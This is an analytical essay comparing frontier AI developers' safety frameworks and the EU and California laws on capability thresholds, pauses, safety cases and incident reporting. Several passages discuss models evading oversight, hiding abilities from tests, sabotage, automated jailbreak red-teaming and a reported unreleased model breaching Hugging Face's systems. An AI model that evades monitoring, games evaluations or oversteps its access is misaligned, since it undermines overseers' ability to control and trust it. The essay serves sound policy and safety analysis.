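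OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not assign any tier its own response. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve continued development and internal use. This implies some limit on development, but the framework does not state one. Only the Preparedness Framework explicitly orders a halt. California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under its law, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. A model that reaches the top cyber tier in both frameworks would therefore trigger a halt under the Preparedness Framework, but the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow does not explicitly require one.

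Astra may also have created a problem under the EU code, which, as METR quotes it, calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's top cyber tier has the same definition as Critical, so if a model reached that level, the company would seem to need a fourth tier.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities that would make each route possible. It has five levels, one each for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation and two for AI research. The weapons level also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI tracks only as a research subject. Google DeepMind does not define "severe" with a number, and its thresholds depend on "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe, so outsiders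 would find it difficult to tell from the text alone whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds more explicitly than OpenAI does. It runs early-warning evaluations before the first external release of a new frontier model. It fully reassesses later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. A model that reaches an alert threshold might cross the critical level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind can test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress speeds up enough to make the safety buffer too small.

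When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying mitigations. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan can include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets staff respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, which might be tempting shortly before a launch.

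At a critical level, the main responses are better security and a safety case. Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, it recommends Level 3. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, even if this greatly hinders innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build much more dangerous systems.

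These security levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind considers them of limited use if other developers ignore them. It may also accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate. Its reasons for not recommending higher levels are sometimes debatable. For cyberattacks, it acknowledges that state hackers might want to steal the model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. This depends on defenders getting comparable tools in time.

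Google DeepMind's 2026 revision introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and applies to the same kind of attackers as the critical level, but at a smaller scale of harm. Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk at this level but does not require a safety case. With only one threshold, a model just below it would need no new safeguards. The added levels address this weakness.

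The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further mitigations, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model for sensitive work inside Google.

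The September 2025 edition, which METR excerpted, had two illustrative levels for this risk. Google DeepMind made the lower one, which is almost identical to the new tracked level, part of its regular process. It dropped the higher one, which described a model so stealthy that Google could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring its outputs and reasoning. The current framework therefore has no separate threshold for when monitoring stops working, which is roughly what OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes.

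### The other developers

Meta's outcome-based thresholds list specific scenarios that a model might "uniquely enable". In one scenario, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish for much less than the black-market price. In another, it finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. These descriptions are more concrete than Google DeepMind's, and an evaluator could design a test around them. But the word "uniquely" makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model might not meet it if criminals could get the same help elsewhere.

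Meta's list also includes automated scams that cause widespread economic damage, a kind of harm that Karnofsky thought might not justify a tripwire. Meta treats automated AI research as something that could make a model's other abilities more dangerous, but does not list it as a danger in itself.

Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It chose qualitative descriptions because they are flexible and the science of risk assessment is young. Its medium level for weapons begins when a model gives an expert some help with a known weapon, a lower bar than any of OpenAI's weapons thresholds. Amazon has a single critical threshold for each of its three risks. G42 tracks only biological threats and cyberattacks, but it promises work on specialised biological design tools, which can be dangerous even if they cannot hold a conversation.

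NVIDIA bases its assessment on a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The risks it lists range from weapons and cyberattacks to persuasion and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Discrimination would usually fall short of OpenAI's severity criterion, however serious it is for the people affected. METR observes that NVIDIA and Cohere both emphasise risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophe.

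### Similar dangers, different thresholds

The biological thresholds differ in how much the user already knows and how far the model must get them toward a weapon. G42 describes a user with only introductory experience of biology, Anthropic someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Under Amazon's threshold, the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" the weapon.

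Suppose a model lets some science graduates make a known pathogen, but most who try fail and none can spread it effectively. OpenAI would probably rate this model High, because creating the threat is enough to meet its threshold. The model would fall short of Amazon's threshold. Google DeepMind's rating would depend on how much expected harm the model added, which requires estimating how many people would try.

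The companies would also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed when new models come out, so they should avoid the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Both companies may still consider rivals' models when they choose safeguards. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools. If those include other AI models, the same ability could count as material uplift one year and not the next.

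The thresholds differ more for automated AI research. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it only serves as a very good assistant to each researcher. Anthropic's older threshold required a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and Google DeepMind's automation threshold requires one that could do the work of any of its AI teams at about the same cost. Amazon's requires a model that replaces human researchers and fully automates frontier development. A company using Amazon's threshold could see its research speed up greatly before it had to respond.

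An early threshold is useful only if it leads to action, and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI says the level's purpose is to ensure significant progress on safety research, operations and security before a model becomes Critical. The High level is therefore closer to an alert threshold than to a point at which the model itself is dangerous.

### Descriptions and scores

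Most developers describe their thresholds in words and leave the choice of tests to their staff, but xAI set numerical limits on specific benchmarks. Its benchmark for weapons, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, mixes harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To be released, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The model must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases.

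These limits are easy to check if outsiders can see the benchmark, but they may not offer much protection. If a model answered one restricted question in 20 at random, a person who asked 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one answer. Refusals are not random in this way, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the calculation shows that a 5% limit is not very strict for someone prepared to keep asking. The honesty limit is looser still, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass.

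xAI's weapons limit also measures something different from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what it could do if someone got past its safeguards. xAI measures how often a model refuses, so a very dangerous model with well-trained refusals could get a better score than a harmless one that answers everything. That tells xAI something about its safeguards, but little about what a thief would gain from the weights. For cyberattacks, xAI had set no number. It relied on ordinary refusals because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

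Magic's policy tied action to a score on a public coding benchmark, which is about as close as a framework comes to a purely numerical tripwire. Anyone can see whether a model has reached the score, so the company has little room to reinterpret the result. But a coding score measures general skill. It may rise because a model has become better at building websites, and a model trained mainly on biology could be dangerous while scoring badly. Companies that build coding models also compete on these benchmarks, so a successful one should expect to reach the threshold in the normal course of business.

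A score like this is better suited to deciding when to start looking for danger. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for its four risks before it deployed frontier coding models, and said the dangerous levels of ability it described were only illustrations. In one of them, a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The time and budget are precise, but the developer would still have to decide what "substantial" meant. METR still listed Magic's policy among the twelve in December 2025.

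OpenAI's approach falls between Magic's and Microsoft's. The company sets test scores in advance but can use its judgement to override them. This keeps a mediocre benchmark from being decisive, but the framework does not include the scores, so the public cannot hold the company to them. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the scores and explaining any decision to depart from them.

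### Release, development and the duty to stop

METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have both. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither.

The commitments differ more than the totals suggest. OpenAI's is the most explicit, because its framework contains the words "halt further development", but this applies only at the Critical level. Meta promises to stop development only if it cannot mitigate the risk, so it can keep working as long as it believes a solution exists.

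METR counted Google DeepMind on the basis of the 2025 edition of its framework. The 2026 edition gives only weak support for including the company, and it contains no instruction to stop training a model. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment mitigations before external release, but not for internal use or further development. For AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, such as automating research or building the company's security systems, but not for further development. Training depends only on security mitigations, and Google DeepMind can decide that its existing security is adequate.

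Restricting only the release can be reasonably defended, because a model on a secure server cannot help a terrorist who has no access to it, and developers need to work on a model to make it safer. The argument is weaker for dangers that do not require an outside user. A model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, and one that can escape its test environment may do so during testing. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

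OpenAI has since extended its controls to earlier stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model advances from one stage to the next. The company also states that, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. These rules apply even if no one has shown that a model is High or Critical.

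## The case for judging overall risk instead of fixed thresholds

Some people would base a safety framework mainly on regular reviews like OpenAI's. They think a developer should use these reviews to judge the total risk from its models, and publish its reasoning, instead of relying on thresholds written years earlier. Such a threshold is a guess about which abilities will matter, how to measure them and which safeguards will work. If the guess is poor, the developer has to follow a bad rule or find a way around it.

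Anthropic, which published the first responsible scaling policy, has moved furthest toward judging overall risk. By the end of February 2026, it had removed most of the fixed rules from that policy.

### Versions 1 and 2

In version 1, Anthropic assigned safeguards to each level of ability and promised not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards for its level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more, according to its announcement of version 3 (2026).

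The testing rules were more exact. Staff had to test at set steps of effective compute and every three months. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also mentions a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It mentions a sixfold safety buffer too, so tests should give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with these rules and found four lapses, listed on its web page on the policy's history (2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Staff had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique for predicting a buffer with any confidence.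 The company judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The delay hardly matters, but the buffer is a real problem for fixed rules, because Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make.

Version 2, from October 2024, was looser. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six and replaced the figures for elicitation and the buffer with general requirements. It changed the threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen justified ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research.

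The largest change was that version 2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas version 1 had required it to run tests it had specified in advance. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 2 kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

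In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped another advance commitment, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It now thought that dangerous abilities did not develop in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to keep out. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could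 steal the weights anyway.

This is a plausible estimate of likelihood, but a single thief who put the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards. Google DeepMind's current framework recommends protection against insiders for a comparable weapons threshold. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as the company had to meet it.

### How version 3 works

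Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by 8 July. The policy still contains capability thresholds. Next to each one, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The table gives the thresholds in version 3.4. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for the two chemical and biological levels.

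| Threshold | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Keep up ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it |
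| CB-2: can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the likeliest threats and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
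| Automated research: does, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security projects, thorough logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

CB-1 keeps the wording of Anthropic's older biological threshold, but CB-2 has already changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with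 millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and judges the model's effect against a world that has only the AI of 2023.

A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has such a specialist might have reached the February threshold but would probably not reach the May one. The May threshold newly covers a model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic made the change to track the threat more closely, but an outsider comparing models from before and after it would be using two different thresholds.

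The threshold for automated research has been harder still to define. In February, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost;
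- AI progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified that the second condition is not met if AI is doing much of the work but overall progress is steady or slowing, because nothing then suggests a runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect recursive self-improvement, but it means a company could depend heavily on its models for research without meeting the condition, as long as some other bottleneck kept progress steady.

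### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. For each kind of threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, considers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and discusses whether it meets its own industry-wide recommendations. It must then explain why the benefits justify the risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic recognising the added risk.

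The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, usually hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. The company must then also describe how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described could still happen under these rules, but Anthropic has to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

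Anthropic hopes to make outside review a normal practice. For now, the policy requires it only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly, but they cannot block a decision. Inside the company, at least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could see it.

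Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) contains dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic does not regard the goals as binding, but it promises to report its progress and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. The roadmap's updates give some idea of how this has worked.

Anthropic's best result was in red-teaming. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence in February that it could build an internal method for finding jailbreaks as good as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses). It finished nearly three months early. The company compared its automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or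 two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May to September 2026 so it could work on more basic improvements. In October, it retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals would be most useful. It had done less adversarial testing of its own safety arguments than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These may be good decisions, and the public can at least see them, but Anthropic faces no penalty for missing a goal.

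The timing is also a concern. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its target date for the broad security upgrade is 1 July 2027.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Before version 3, Anthropic undertook not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped this unconditional duty. It must still delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one past the automated-research threshold:

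- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

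If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

A model that reached CB-2 without also automating AI research would therefore not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. A close race in which one competitor was careless, the situation that led the company to rewrite the policy, would not oblige it to delay either. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies, and the duty to delay does not begin when the evidence is poor.

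Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still pause for other reasons, and the company now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It used this freedom in November 2026, when it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic believes the old policy led to better safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks. But the company had also expected that whenever a model crossed a threshold, it could persuade other developers and governments to act too by showing them what it had found.

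This mostly failed because Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. For biological weapons, quick tests could no longer show whether a model had done so. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but other developers had little reason to follow when Anthropic itself was uncertain.

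Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company also quotes RAND's view that Level 5 security, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". A promise to reach that standard or stop would in practice have required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

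Its broader argument is that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Whether this is right depends on how much good a careful developer does by staying near the front. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for staying there in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. His evidence for the benefit is mostly anecdotal, and the conclusion suits a company that wants to keep building models.

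### A tripwire removed as it came near

Critics object mainly to the timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy containing the threshold with version 3.

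A promise to stop does not constrain a developer until the developer is close to having to stop. If the developer can rewrite the promise at that point, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He finds nothing in the new thresholds and plans that seems likely to bind the company in an important way, and gives more weight to the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the need for senior approval.

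Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. That would be before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have been the original reason. But this does not fully answer the charge, because someone inside the company could have seen early in 2025 where the thresholds were leading. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, and thinks that some of the old requirements distorted its safety work. GovAI concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

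The argument was still going on in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3 among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices cost the company a lot.

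They are good evidence about Anthropic's present leaders. But people ask for commitments in advance partly because leaders and incentives change, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

Anthropic would probably have struggled to keep its old promise anyway, because the safeguards it would have required next were undefined or out of reach. But under the old policy, an outsider could argue that Anthropic was breaking that promise by training a model without adequate safeguards. Under version 3, outside the two situations that require a delay, the clearest breach would be a failure to publish or follow a procedure. Anthropic commissions an outside review of compliance about once a year, which checks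 for such failures but does not assess whether the company's decisions were safe.

### OpenAI's rewrite and the safety case

In August 2026, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, explaining that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so had not been monitoring it.

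OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. This supports the view that some safeguards should not wait for a finding that a particular model is dangerous. However, OpenAI's mistake was one of judgement, and a system based on overall assessments of risk would depend on judgement even more.

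In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs continue. The developer must identify how a system could cause serious harm, argue that each way is unlikely enough, give the evidence and explain what could make the argument wrong. The main difference from a tripwire is that training can't continue if the evidence for safety is poor, whereas a tripwire may not trigger if the evidence is too poor to show that a threshold has been crossed.

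As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test misses 30% of dangerous models and correctly clears 80% of harmless ones. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04

or 4%. Under a tripwire that requires a positive result, the developer carries on. If it instead needs a safety case showing that the chance is below 1%, it has to wait or find more evidence. Clean results from two more tests of the same quality would bring the chance down to about 0.6%, but only if the tests fail independently. A model that hid its ability in one test would probably hide it in the others.

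Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this type about misaligned models. One of its eight main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is unknown to the company. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. From each of these alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on combining them.

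The combination is weaker if all four share a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could affect several of the four. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so its case depends heavily on the claim that the misalignment is absent. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

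A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a release. Staff can test a finished model before releasing it, but during training they have to argue from earlier models and unfinished versions about what the next stage will produce, and repeat the argument as the run proceeds. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. The company gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024 because it could not forecast such changes with confidence, and a safety case for training would need much the same forecast.

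A safety case shifts the burden of proof only if the developer must stop when it cannot make the case. In version 3, Anthropic recommends strong arguments for safety at every threshold, but when it acts alone, it does not generally promise to stop if it lacks them. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

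## The case for triggers set in law

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, nobody outside the company could stop it. People who want triggers written into law see this as the basic defect of a voluntary framework. A law binds a company whether or not it still agrees, and applies to developers that would never have volunteered. It also holds competitors in the same market to the same rule, so a careful developer loses less by complying.

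The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a narrower argument. Its findings acknowledge that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry practice, but conclude that reporting had to be mandatory because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Daniel Didech, who sponsored a similar law in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. He argued that governments had built safeguards for each of these technologies rather than banning it or leaving it alone.

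The new AI laws are weaker than aviation regulation. An aviation regulator sets the safety standard and can ground an aircraft that fails to meet it. The three American state laws on frontier AI mostly require a developer to write its own standard, publish it and follow it. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power, but it also leaves developers to define most of the dangerous capabilities.

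### The European Union's compute threshold

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk.

Developers can estimate this figure for an ordinary language model by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

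6 × (1 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

which is just under the EU line. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over. The developer should not feel safe at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, because the Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know their computing budget before training starts, so the duty can begin well before anyone can test the model. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

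Once the presumption applies, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

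A signatory defines risk tiers based on capabilities, decides which risks it will accept, and undertakes to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This commitment can require it to stop development as well as release, although the developer writes and applies the criteria. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model, so at least one outsider can examine the reasoning.

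In the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A developer could treat those conditions as tripwires and reopen the decision when one occurs. But the framework covers released models, and unreleased ones only in some cases, so it gives less protection against dangers that arise during development.

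The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

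These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

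### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 has a compute trigger and a revenue trigger. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but only large ones must publish and follow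 a safety framework. A laboratory with billions of dollars of investment and no product to sell would not need a framework, however dangerous its model.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not specify where any threshold should lie. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading control. This definition determines which risks the framework must address, but does not limit how much risk a developer may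 take.

Suppose one company promises to halt training if its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". Both frameworks could satisfy SB 53. If both companies' models gain this ability and both companies keep training them, the state can penalise only the first company. Because SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, it gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken an existing promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

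A company must still follow its framework, and the law forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Critics have already accused OpenAI of a breach. The full statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

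### What counts as an incident

A developer in California has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
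- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

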